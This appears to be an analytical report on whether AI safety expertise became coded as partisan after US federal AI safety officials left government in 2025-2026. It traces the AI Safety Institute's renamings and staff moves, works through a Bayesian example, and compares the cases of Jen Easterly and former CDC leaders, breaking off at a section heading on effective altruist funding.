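# Partisan coding of AI safety expertise after officials leave government

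## The federal AI safety offices and where their officials went

In government, AI safety work means testing advanced artificial intelligence systems for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, and writing guidance on how to limit the harm they could do. The United States created a federal office for this work in 2023, under President Joe Biden. After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many of the people who had led the office or written the policy behind it took jobs at universities, research institutes, AI companies and, in at least one case, a group that drafts AI policy for Democrats. Their moves raise a question about partisan coding, in which observers come to treat a person, office or subject as belonging to one party, whatever its actual views. If the people who know how to test AI systems look like one party's future staff, the other party may not want to bring their knowledge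 back into government.

### One office, three names

The Department of Commerce announced the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST does not regulate, so the institute worked through agreements with companies. In its first year, it arranged with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, to test their models before release, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

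The U.S. AI Safety Institute's leaders came from government, universities and AI research. In February 2024, the Department of Commerce announced Elizabeth Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Kelly was a special assistant to the president who had helped shape Biden's executive order on AI. Tabassi was a senior NIST scientist who had led the agency's work on a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Later that year, the department announced five more leaders (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of the most advanced models. Adam Russell came from the University of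 Southern California, Rob Reich from Stanford, Mark Latonero from the White House science office and Mara Quintero Campbell from another part of the Commerce Department.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's combative *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and told the center to guard against burdensome foreign rules on American technology. The duties changed less than the tone. The center was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which is close to what the department had hired Christiano to do a year earlier. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*,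 MacKenzie, the spokesman for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, credited bipartisan support for the survival of the institute's core mission, though the group lobbies for such work and had every reason to stress continuity.

*What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, by the VentureBeat journalist Carl Franzen (2026), reports that on 29 September 2026 Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". The office took its third and current name that autumn, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are nearly word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

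The office has lacked settled leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. According to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI security agency head resigns*, a Commerce official said Fall's appointment was temporary from the outset, and the department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. It had not done so by 8 November, when ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

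The AP reporter also found that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular models had stopped. NIST has since listed a guide from the renamed center on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan, reported by the technology news site The Information, to bring three senior CAISSI officials into the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The Information relied on an unnamed White House official, but two former officials gave the AP a similar account, saying that staff had received an informal request to report to a White House office.

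### Why officials leave

A change of president affects officials differently depending on how the government hired them. Much of the confusion about a partisan exodus from AI safety comes from treating officials hired in different ways as one group.

Political appointees serve at the pleasure of the president or of a department head the president chose, and they expect to leave when the presidency changes hands. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, and Ben Buchanan, his White House adviser on AI, would have left in January 2025 even if the new administration had shared all their views about testing. Kelly, who had come to the institute from a political post at the White House, left in February. In her parting message on LinkedIn, she called the institute's mission vital and its future bright. An appointee's departure around a change of administration is almost no evidence of whether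 the incoming party objects to the appointee's field, though where the appointee goes next may be better evidence.

Career civil servants, by contrast, serve under presidents of both parties. The law protects them from dismissal for partisan reasons, so they ordinarily leave because they resign, they retire or the government abolishes their post. Tabassi is the clearest example in the institute's leadership. The ordinary rules did not require her to leave. When Brookings (2025) announced on 30 January 2025 that she would direct its AI and emerging technology programme, it cited more than 25 years of service under Democratic and Republican administrations.

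This protection is weaker for new federal employees, who serve a probationary period during which a manager can dismiss them with little process. AISI was barely a year old, so most of its staff were still on probation in February 2025, when Axios reported that the administration had included the institute in a mass dismissal of probationary employees. Axios could not establish whether officials singled out the institute for its subject or simply dismissed the people who were easiest to fire. Jim Secreto, formerly Raimondo's deputy chief of staff, argued that even a government with a different policy would benefit from keeping "top-notch technical and nonpartisan staff".

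Another group is temporary technical hires, the engineers and scientists who join government for a fixed term, on a fellowship or on loan from a university or nonprofit. The Biden administration relied on them heavily. The White House's *Growing the Commitment to Public Service in the Technology Ecosystem* (2024) described a "talent surge" in which agencies and programmes such as the U.S. Digital Service and the Presidential Innovation Fellows were hiring hundreds of AI professionals. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows a nonprofit to keep paying the salary of someone it lends to a federal office. Temporary hires leave when their term ends without renewal, or sooner if they are dismissed. TechStory, rewriting another outlet's report, says that hundreds of recent technology hires who were on probation or held "term" positions were dismissed in 2025.

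Temporary hires also bring existing affiliations into government. Reich was on public service leave from Stanford and kept his professorship while he advised the institute. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes a more contentious case, which the Washington Examiner traced through public-records requests. Jason Matheny, a senior White House technology adviser in 2021 and 2022, had recruited staff under a little-known statute, and he and his recruits had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. For people with such ties, a later job at an aligned organization may be a return to an old employer or circle, and an observer who looks only at their move out of government will mistake the existing connection for a new one.

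### Where they went

The table follows twelve officials from AISI, the White House and the Commerce Department, and the evidence for them is uneven. For Tabassi and Christiano, it comes from the organizations that recruited them, Brookings and the OpenAI Foundation (the charity that controls OpenAI). For Kelly and Buchanan, it comes from biographies, Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* and the Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*. For the other eight, it comes from *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), a newsletter by the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group that wants a future Democratic administration to keep such people out of senior posts. The newsletter reports where people worked in August 2026, which may not have been their first job after government, so those eight rows still need to be confirmed by a first-hand source.

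The kind of appointment is inferred from the post each person held. "Unclear" means that an appointee, a civil servant or an official on loan from another agency might fill the post.

| Official | Government post | Kind of appointment | Employer afterwards | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, AISI; earlier White House economic council | Political | Anthropic | Left February 2025 | Concordia |
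| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer, AISI; NIST scientist | Career | Brookings | January 2025 | Brookings |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, AISI | Technical hire | Still an adviser at the center; also OpenAI Foundation board | September 2026 | OpenAI Foundation |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser for AI | Political | Johns Hopkins University | Left 2025 | Berkman Klein Center |
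| Gina Raimondo | Secretary of Commerce | Political | RAISE US, a nonprofit on AI and jobs | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council | Unclear | Anthropic | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Benjamin Della Rocca | National Security Council | Unclear | Anthropic | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Kristine Lee | National Security Council | Unclear | Anthropic | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
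| Morgan Dwyer | Commerce, semiconductor (CHIPS) office | Unclear | OpenAI | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Benjamin Schwartz | Commerce, semiconductor (CHIPS) office | Unclear | OpenAI | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Sasha Baker | National Security Council; Defense Department | Unclear | OpenAI | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |
| Alicia Romano | National Security Council; State Department | Unclear | Meta | By August 2026 | Revolving Door Project |

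Eight of the twelve work for AI companies, but that proportion means very little because most of the names come from the Revolving Door Project, which looked for people who had joined the AI industry. Of the four people identified through other sources, one went to an AI company, one to a think tank and one to a university, while Christiano ended up at the same federal office. Four people are too few to support a percentage. The table also omits Campbell, Latonero, Reich and Russell from the 2024 leadership, for lack of a first-hand record of what each did next.

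Of these officials, Christiano has the background that best fits the stereotype of a partisan or movement expert, but his career fits it least. He came from nonprofit AI safety research, joined the government under Biden and stayed under Trump. When he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, the foundation presented his experience under two administrations as a qualification and still listed him as a senior technical adviser at the center. According to the announcement, he is recused from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. He can therefore still advise the government, but he can no longer do the evaluation work it first hired him for.

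Two wider counts seem to disagree because they started from opposite ends. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) started from the companies. Its researchers looked for senior Biden officials on the payrolls or boards of AI developers, chip makers, defence contractors, lobbying groups and venture capital firms, and checked their work histories against professional biographies and government records. The list had 98 names by 3 August 2026 and more than 100 about a week later. Of these officials, 22 had gone to OpenAI, 14 to Anthropic, 9 to Meta and 3 to Palantir, a defence and data company. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for about a third of the list, and the rest are spread across a very broadly defined industry. The figures fit poorly with a remark by David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, quoted in MRC Free Speech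 America's *Trump AI Czar Sacks Blasts Biden Ties* (2026). He named only Anthropic as the place where Biden's AI staff had gone.

The list shows that many former officials joined the industry, but not what share did, because it leaves out anyone who went to a university, a state government or a law firm with no AI business. It also covers more than AI safety, since Dwyer and Schwartz worked on semiconductor investment and many of the others worked on defence or diplomacy. The group concedes that some senior officials who were not political appointees may have meant to stay but been forced out by the administration's attacks on the civil service.

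Pirate Wires, a technology and politics outlet, looked up what 35 former Biden staff members who had dealt with AI policy were now doing, along with ten "less partisan" staff from a Defense Department office. Most of the leading figures had gone to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry. This is the better kind of evidence here because the review included people regardless of what kind of employer they later joined.

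One still can't generalize from this sample with much confidence. Pirate Wires covers the alumni it considers most likely to matter to future AI policy, which favours prominent people. Prominent policy advisers can usually find a fellowship or a professorship, whereas an engineer who spent a year running tests at AISI may find comparable work only at the companies that build the models. "Touched AI policy" is also a much wider category than AI safety, and Pirate Wires gives no figure for "most". The outlet is openly scornful of Biden's caution about AI, but if anything that makes its main finding more credible, because a hostile reviewer would have had reason to report it if many officials had joined one company.

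Political appointees left government en masse, as they would have under any new president of the other party. They went to several kinds of employers. The largest share of the prominent AI policy staff appears to have gone to universities and think tanks, and a substantial minority, including the institute's first director, to AI companies.

Few of the people in these records joined organizations that openly serve the Democratic Party. The clearest example of such an organization is the American Innovation Policy Forum. Alumni of the Obama and Biden administrations launched it in July 2026 to define a center-left position on AI before the 2028 election, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026). Its founder, Alex Roark, came from the Federal Communications Commission, not from AISI. Former senior officials are to sit on its advisory council, and a seat there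 can tie someone to a party more visibly than a salaried university job.

Critics also have in mind moves to the network around effective altruism (EA), a philosophy and social movement whose followers try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them regard advanced AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe, and the movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has paid for much of the research and policy work on that danger. In this report, an EA-funded organization is one that gets much of its money from such donors. The table contains no clear case of an official who left the government for one, leaving aside Anthropic, whose connections to the movement are disputed. In MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a biography for a research training programme, Christiano describes himself as both executive director of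 the Alignment Research Center and a technical adviser to the government, so he holds the nonprofit and government posts at the same time.

Turnover has affected Trump's own team as well as Democrats. Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, Trump's first two senior AI advisers, both stepped down during 2026, though Sacks went on to the president's technology advisory council, according to the AP. Thomas Lind, head of policy for the national cyber director, was planning to leave in June. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described his departure as a further drain on the administration's technical expertise. People with AI policy skills have good job offers outside government under any president, and those offers explain some of the departures since 2025.

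### The political calendar

On 3 November 2026 Democrats won control of the House and the Senate. Franzen notes that this lets them investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block nominees, but does not by itself reverse any executive policy. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and the current presidential term runs until January 2029.

Congress could act to restore the government's AI safety capacity two years before a new president could. From early 2027, it could write the testing office into law, with its own budget and mandate. The law would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, and in practice either route would require Republican support. The president could also restore capacity by executive action, including rehiring people who left. Unless Trump chooses to do so, that must wait for a successor, who may or may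 not be a Democrat.

The timing matters because the departures could make one of these two routes harder and the other easier. One claim is that AI safety expertise comes to look partisan when officials who worked on it join organizations that effective altruists fund or that the governing party regards as working for its opponents. Republicans then have a reason to distrust both the people and the subject, which makes a restoration supported by both parties harder to achieve. The opposing claim is that the same organizations keep the experts employed, current in their field and in touch with one another, so a sympathetic administration could bring them back within months instead of building a staff from nothing.

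## What it means for expertise to be coded as partisan

Expertise is coded as partisan when observers associate a person, an office or a subject with one party and trust it more or less for that reason. Whether the departures make a bipartisan restoration harder therefore depends more on these observers than on the officials who left. Any claim about partisan coding has to specify the observers, because they can disagree. A former testing official may look like a Democrat to a White House aide who has only read her résumé, but like a neutral technician to a Republican senator whose staff she has briefed for years.

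Some experts coded as partisan are loyal to the party that observers assign them to, and others have never voted for it. The definition covers both because a president who distrusts an expert will not hire her, whether or not the distrust is fair.

The cleanest way to detect partisan coding is to keep an expert's words the same, change her employer, and see whether people believe her less, as credibility experiments do. Nobody can rerun a real appointment that way, so the evidence is mostly the reasons people give for their decisions and how well those reasons fit the expert's career.

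### Four things that resemble it

Partisan coding depends on how an audience sees an official. People often confuse it with the official's own party loyalty, as shown by her votes, donations and party registration, but either can exist without the other. For example, Republicans may distrust an official who has never given money to Democrats.

Political control of an agency concerns who gives the orders. Presidents use it to change an agency's mission, name and leaders, as when the Commerce Department turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. An agency can change hands several times while both parties still regard its staff as technicians. Political control leads to partisan coding only when people start to judge the staff's work by which party is in charge.

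Voters can also disagree along party lines about a policy but agree on whose expertise to rely on. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026) reports that 91% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans said parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school. A parent who opposes the requirement may still accept government scientists' figures on how well a vaccine works. Likewise, a Republican may oppose mandatory testing of AI models and still want to read the results.

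Partisan coding and a party's reputation for handling an issue both link a party to an issue, but they can predict opposite hiring decisions. Reputation is a judgement about the party. If voters came to think that Democrats handled AI risk better, a Republican president might hire well-known safety experts to close the gap. But if he thought that those experts were Democrats, he would avoid them.

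### Persons, offices and subjects

A government's options depend on what observers have coded as partisan. If they distrust only certain people, the government can restore its capacity by hiring others. If they distrust the office, the government can rename it or move the work elsewhere. If they distrust the subject, neither step helps, because they already distrust anyone who knows how to test an AI model for dangerous abilities.

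In 2025, the Trump administration dropped the AI Safety Institute's name but kept most of its duties. It seems to have distrusted the office more than the subject.

Partisan coding can spread because people use what they know about one person or organization to guess at the politics of another. An office appears on the résumé of everyone who worked there, so people who distrust the office can easily come to distrust its former staff. A well-known leader can also make an organization look partisan by joining it. A subject is most vulnerable to partisan coding when people know it mainly through a single office or a few famous names.

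The best evidence on how far partisan coding spreads comes from public health, where pollsters have asked separately about the office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the subject. Republicans' trust in the CDC, the main federal public health agency, fell from 90% in March 2020 to 40% in September 2023, according to *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC*, a summary of polls by the health research organization KFF. Democrats' trust fell after Trump returned to the presidency and put Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, in charge of the health department. In January 2026, 55% of Democrats trusted the agency for reliable vaccine information, down from 88% in September 2023 (KFF, 2026).

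Polls differ on whether Republicans now trust the CDC more than Democrats do. In the Harvard survey, Democrats' trust in the agency's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34% in a year, while Republicans' rose from 63% to 67%. In KFF's poll, taken about two months earlier, Democrats still trusted the agency more than Republicans did, by 55% to 43%. The questions differed, and the order of Harvard's may have exaggerated the partisan split. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in PBS's *Only half of U.S. adults trust the CDC's public health recommendations* that the Harvard interviewers had first asked two explicitly political questions. Both polls support a steep fall in Democrats' trust, but it is less certain that they now trust the agency less than Republicans do.

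Opinion on vaccines themselves moved much less. In Harvard's 2026 survey, 77% of adults supported vaccine requirements for schools, within the range of the previous five years. KFF found that at least eight in ten people in each party considered the measles and polio vaccines safe for children, but 79% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were confident in COVID-19 vaccines. Distrust is largely limited to the contested COVID-19 vaccines and not the older ones. Something similar could happen with AI. Republicans who associate work on misinformation with censorship may still support testing whether AI models can help with biological weapons.

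People can also judge an office's staff separately from its leaders. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Stark Divide* (2026) found that 67% of adults had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies, while 43% had confidence in the agencies' leaders. These figures combine the parties, so they don't show whether both Republicans and Democrats make this distinction. But they suggest that a change of leadership doesn't necessarily ruin the standing of all the staff.

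### Inferring partisanship from jobs

Most observers never see an AI testing office at work, but they may well read about where its staff went next. They can reasonably learn something from that. How much they should learn depends on what they expected beforehand and on what jobs were available.

An observer might use Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence, to decide between two views of an office. In this invented example, she gives a 20% probability to the partisan view, on which each person who leaves has a 70% chance of joining an aligned group, meaning one that works with the party in question. She gives an 80% probability to the mixed view, on which that chance is 30%.

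Her starting odds on the partisan view are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each leaver who joins an aligned group multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, about 2.33, and each leaver who goes elsewhere divides them by the same number. If *a* people join aligned groups and *b* go elsewhere, the new odds are

0.25 × (7/3)^(*a* − *b*).

If eight of the ten former officials are in aligned groups, the two who aren't cancel two of the eight, which leaves six multiplications. These raise the odds of the partisan view to about 40 to 1, a probability of about 98%. If five of the ten are in aligned groups, everything cancels and her probability stays at 20%. If three are, it falls below 1%.

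The weak point is the figure of 0.3, which assumes that people leaving a mixed office can choose among many employers. Suppose instead that only aligned groups will hire them, because the government won't and neither will companies or universities that want its goodwill. Seven in ten people leaving a mixed office might then also join aligned groups, while the rest retire or wait. Both views would predict the same moves, so the moves would not be evidence for either, and the observer should stay at 20% even if all ten people join aligned groups.

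She may not know how open the job market was. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that only aligned groups were hiring, eight aligned moves out of ten should raise her estimate from 20% to about 33%. Further aligned moves could not raise it much more, because a mixed office would also produce them if only aligned groups were hiring. An observer who doesn't consider who else was hiring would reach an estimate of 98% from the same evidence.

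Observers can also err by overlooking former officials who did not join party-linked groups. News outlets may report that a former official has joined such a group, but they probably won't report that one has returned to a chemistry department. Observers who do hear of the chemist may dismiss her as an exception. The table gives the probability each kind of observer would assign to the partisan view.

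| Leavers in aligned groups, out of ten | Counts all ten, assumes an open job market | Knows that only aligned groups were hiring | Assumes an open market, counts only the aligned moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 20% | over 99% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | under 1% | 20% | 76% |

The bottom row is the most worrying. Seven of the ten people who left went elsewhere, which is strong evidence that the office was mixed, but someone who noticed only the other three would conclude that it was probably partisan. Readers can easily make this mistake with the Revolving Door Project's list of former officials in the AI industry if they treat it as a record of everyone who left.

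The calculation also counts each move as separate evidence. If one official joins a company and then recruits two former colleagues, the three moves are better evidence of her professional contacts than of the office's politics.

An observer who decides that an office was partisan will apply that judgment to everyone who worked there. If eight of ten departing officials join groups aligned with a party, the observer will also discount advice from the other two. An official may therefore gain little by choosing a neutral employer if most of her colleagues did not.

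### Jen Easterly

Jen Easterly directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect power plants, banks and voting systems, from 2021 to 2025. Her earlier career gave little reason to regard her as one party's expert. According to CISA (2021), she had worked for Condoleezza Rice in George W. Bush's White House and on counterterrorism in Barack Obama's White House, and the Senate confirmed her by unanimous consent.

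On 29 July 2025, the US Military Academy at West Point announced that Easterly, a former cadet there, would hold a distinguished chair in its social sciences department. Laura Loomer, a far-right activist with no government post, complained online about "Biden holdovers" who had "worked to silence Trump supporters". *Ex-Biden official yanked from West Point blames ‘casually manufactured outrage’*, by Baio in The Independent, quotes the post and Easterly's reply that she was a "lifelong independent". On 30 July, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll ordered the academy to end the agreement.

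The case is hard to interpret because there are at least two explanations besides partisan coding. One is that Driscoll objected to Easterly's record. Republicans had long accused CISA of censorship over its work against misinformation about elections and COVID-19, which Easterly denied, and Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the military was not turning cadets into "censorship activists" (Stars and Stripes, 2025). If Driscoll shared that view, he was judging her record, fairly or not. The other explanation is retaliation. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the administration began to target Easterly after she spoke at a conference about three months earlier and criticized Trump's demands for loyalty. A president can punish a critic regardless of her party.

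The Army's account does not settle the matter. A spokesperson spoke of preparing officers for the modern battlefield, and the Washington Examiner's *Army secretary orders West Point to terminate job offer* noted that the memo called the agreement "gratuitous" without a clear explanation.

Loomer's complaint is a plainer example of coding, because parts of it do not fit Easterly's career. Easterly was not a holdover, because she had left her post months before. Loomer also tied her to Nina Jankowicz, who had led a short-lived Biden administration board on disinformation. Jankowicz said the two had never worked together, according to CyberScoop's *Army Secretary forces West Point to rescind appointment given to Easterly* (2025). The holdover label and the tie to Jankowicz both assign Easterly to a group instead of describing something she did. Driscoll acted the next day, so he probably gave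 the complaint some weight, but how much he cared about party, her record or her criticism of the president is a guess.

On 15 January 2026, RSAC, which runs one of the world's largest cybersecurity conferences, named Easterly chief executive (RSAC, 2026). Within hours, senior administration officials were discussing whether to cancel their attendance, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA to cease participation at RSAC conference* (2026). Eight days after the appointment, speakers from CISA, the FBI and the National Security Agency were no longer on the schedule. CISA said that it regularly reviewed such events to make good use of taxpayers' money, but it did not answer when Cybersecurity Dive asked why it had made its decision only after RSAC hired her.

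This case is about as close as real events come to a test in which the employer changes and the words stay the same. The agencies had agreed to speak on panels about incident response and foreign hacking before the conference changed its chief executive. Distrust of the new chief executive had spread to the conference. It may still have been aimed at a critic more than at a supposed Democrat, since an administration with a personal grudge would have behaved the same way.

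None of Easterly's destinations worked for the Democratic Party. Besides West Point and RSAC, she has held a visiting fellowship at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, according to the school's *Jen Easterly* page. The arithmetic above would count her as a leaver who went elsewhere, and as evidence that her old office was mixed. The administration still shunned her. But Easterly was the public face of a controversial agency, and an engineer who had spent two years testing software there might have attracted no attention.

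### The CDC leaders

On 27 August 2025 the White House fired Susan Monarez, whom Trump had nominated to direct the CDC, less than a month after she took office. Michigan Public's *CDC director is out after less than a month* (2025) quotes a spokesman saying she was not "aligned with" the president's agenda. Monarez later testified that she had refused to endorse vaccine recommendations without scientific support, while Kennedy said she had told him she was untrustworthy. At least four other senior officials resigned that week, including Debra Houry, the chief medical officer, and Demetre Daskalakis, who led the work on immunization. KFF Health News' *Senior CDC Officials Resign After Monarez's Ouster, Citing Concerns Over Scientific Independence* reports that both said they had no jobs lined up.

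So far, this is a case of political control. The White House wanted a director who would follow its policy, and disagreeing with a president is different from belonging to the other party. The departures also came too late to explain why Democrats had begun to lose confidence in the agency. The Annenberg center surveyed the public on 5–18 August, before the firing, and found Democrats' confidence in the main federal health agencies at 65% to 70%, down from 87% to 94% in September 2024 (The Washington Times, 2025).

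Partisan coding became a more plausible description in December, when California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, hired Monarez and Houry as consultants to a new public health initiative. *Governor Newsom announces top former CDC officials to lead public health innovation* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025) mentions that Trump had appointed Monarez, but presents the project as a response to his administration's "retreat from science". Newsom was also a likely 2028 presidential candidate. He denied creating a "shadow CDC", but Garry South, a Democratic strategist, told the Washington Examiner that the project had "all the hallmarks of a government-in-exile" (*Newsom denies creating 'shadow CDC' with 'dream team' new hires*).

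The order of events suggests that the two women had not been Democratic experts all along. They fell out with the administration over vaccine policy, lost or gave up their posts, and only then went to work for a Democrat. Since the federal government was closed to them by then, their accepting California's offer is weak evidence of any earlier loyalty. But someone who first heard of them in December could easily have supposed that they had always been Democratic experts.

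*Gavin Newsom hires former CDC officials to work as public health consultants* (Austin, 2025) quotes Republican criticism of Newsom. Tony Strickland, a state senator, accused him of putting his national ambitions before California's problems, and Steve Hilton, a candidate for governor, attacked his pandemic lockdowns. Neither man's quoted remarks criticize Monarez or Houry. The remarks support the idea that Republicans saw the initiative as partisan because of who ran it, but they provide little evidence about whether Republicans now distrust the two scientists.

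Daniel Jernigan, who had led the CDC's work on emerging infectious diseases, said in WDIY's *Former CDC official explains his decision to leave the agency* (2025) that he might retire but still expected to work in public health. Daskalakis became chief medical officer of a community health center in New York. According to POZ, a magazine about HIV, he also joined the health transition committee of Zohran Mamdani, the city's Democratic mayor-elect.

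Daskalakis's case shows that a single judgement about what counts as an aligned job can greatly change an observer's estimate. Suppose the observer who started at 20% counts Monarez and Houry as having joined an aligned group and Jernigan as having gone elsewhere. If she classes Daskalakis by his job at the health center, the tally is two against two and she stays at 20%. If she classes him by his seat on Mamdani's committee, the tally is three against one, and her estimate of the probability that the CDC's leadership was partisan rises to 58%.

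## When an employer or funder counts as belonging to one side

Most of the organizations former AI officials have joined are as hard to classify as Daskalakis's two posts. Brookings, Anthropic and a university center that depends on one donor are not party organizations, but people in politics sometimes treat them as if they were. To classify an organization, an observer can check whether it shares staff with a party, where its political donations go, whether its policy positions match a party's, and what its opponents call it.

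The tests often give different results because staff, donations and positions are facts about the organization, while a hostile label reflects the people who use it. The label is poor evidence of what the organization does, but it is the most direct evidence of partisan coding.

### Measuring ties to a party

Skinner, Masket and Dulio (2012) measured shared staff directly in *527 Committees and the Political Party Network*. They studied 527s, political groups named after a section of the tax code, which could still raise unlimited donations after a 2002 law stopped the parties from doing so. For the 100 groups that spent the most in the 2004 and 2006 elections, they found the names of officers and key employees in tax filings and searched for where else each person had worked. They then drew a network linking each group to the other organizations where these people had worked. America Coming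 Together, a Democratic group, was linked to nearly three dozen leading Democratic organizations.

The same network shows that a single link proves little. Skinner and colleagues could connect any Republican-leaning group to a Democratic-leaning one in two steps. For example, Patricia Friend, a former head of the flight attendants' union, worked with a left-leaning group but had also served on a safety panel for George W. Bush's administration. That was enough to connect the left-leaning group to the College Republicans. One former Biden official on a company's staff is therefore almost no evidence of alignment. Many former Biden officials and hardly any Republicans would be much better evidence.

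Heaney et al. (2012) studied party delegates and found that when two delegates belonged to the same organization, they came from different parties only 1.78% of the time. Delegates are among the most partisan people in the country, so the figure would probably be higher for engineers. Still, the finding helps explain why someone who works in politics might assume that an organization full of one party's alumni belongs to that party.

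Donations are harder to interpret, because the organization's own gifts may be very different from those of its founders, investors or employees. A charity can't give to candidates, so its critics usually point to its donors' other donations. That is weaker evidence, because a donor may support a party for one reason and a research institute for another.

An organization's positions are easy to compare with a party's, but agreement on one issue may mean only that both read the evidence the same way. The political scientist E. J. Fagan used a broader set of measures in *The Thinkers* (2024), a book about four think tanks that each work closely with one party. The Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute are on the right, and the Center for American Progress and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities are on the left. In an interview with Grossmann (2024), *How think tanks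 drive polarization and policy*, Fagan described collecting about 30,000 of their reports, along with their lobbying disclosures, their testimony to Congress and members' citations of them in debate. Testimony and citations are especially useful because they show whom politicians chose to rely on.

Fagan also compared the think tanks' forecasts with those of neutral experts, such as the Congressional Budget Office. He concluded that Heritage and the Center for American Progress were biased almost every time. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities never disagreed with the neutral experts in the cases he examined, though it presented their findings from a progressive point of view. An organization can therefore work openly with one party and still publish accurate numbers.

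Fagan's results also suggest that AI safety started out fairly neutral. Congress was more polarized on the issues the four think tanks worked on most, and the think tanks did little work on agriculture, transportation or science and technology. Fagan doesn't claim that think tanks alone caused the polarization, and the period he discusses ends in 2017, long before the government had an office for testing AI models. But a former testing official would have had few openly partisan employers in her field.

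### Think tanks and universities

Heritage and the Center for American Progress are each aligned with a party by almost any standard. Fagan told Grossmann that Ronald Reagan gave his department heads a Heritage plan for their agencies and hired many of the people who had written it. John Podesta, Bill Clinton's former chief of staff, founded the Center for American Progress in 2003 as a progressive answer to Heritage. Former senator Tom Daschle worked on a health care plan there before Barack Obama nominated him, unsuccessfully, as health secretary.

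Both are charities that the law bars from election campaigns, so they work through separate political affiliates, according to Roll Call's *Think Tanks or Partisan Advocates?* (2012). Heritage set up Heritage Action in 2010. Capital Research Center's profile of Zachary Albert's book on the subject reports that a growing number of think tanks have created similar affiliates. An affiliate is useful evidence because it reflects the organization's own choice, unlike a founder's private donations.

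The American Innovation Policy Forum, a center-left group that Obama and Biden alumni launched, also counts as belonging to one side. Republicans could reasonably think of an official who joined it as a Democrat.

Brookings, which hired Elham Tabassi from the AI Safety Institute, is a weaker case of a partisan employer. Albert (2025) argues that many research organizations have become trusted party allies, but he names Brookings as a prime example of one that still does responsible research under academic norms. Brookings might look more partisan under the staff test, because any Washington think tank that hires people leaving government will employ many from the party that has just lost power, whatever it thinks of their politics.

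An organization can also lose its alignment with a party. People at the American Enterprise Institute told Fagan that they were no longer insiders in the Republican Party, and by 2024 the institute had been hiring some Democrats and more academics. A Democrat might still see a job there as Republican, even if it earns the employee little trust from Trump's White House.

Universities meet fewer of the tests for belonging to one side. They don't campaign, they employ people with varied views, and they rarely take a collective position on issues such as model testing. The test they are most likely to meet is whether opponents call them partisan, because Republican voters have come to trust universities less, as Grossmann notes. A professorship may therefore look partisan to some Republicans even if the professor's department has no connection to the Democratic Party.

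A university affiliation can also obscure a tie to a particular funder. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got nearly all its money in 2023 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. An observer who considers CSET's funding, and not just its university affiliation, would place it in the network around effective altruism rather than with the universities.

### The effective altruist funding network

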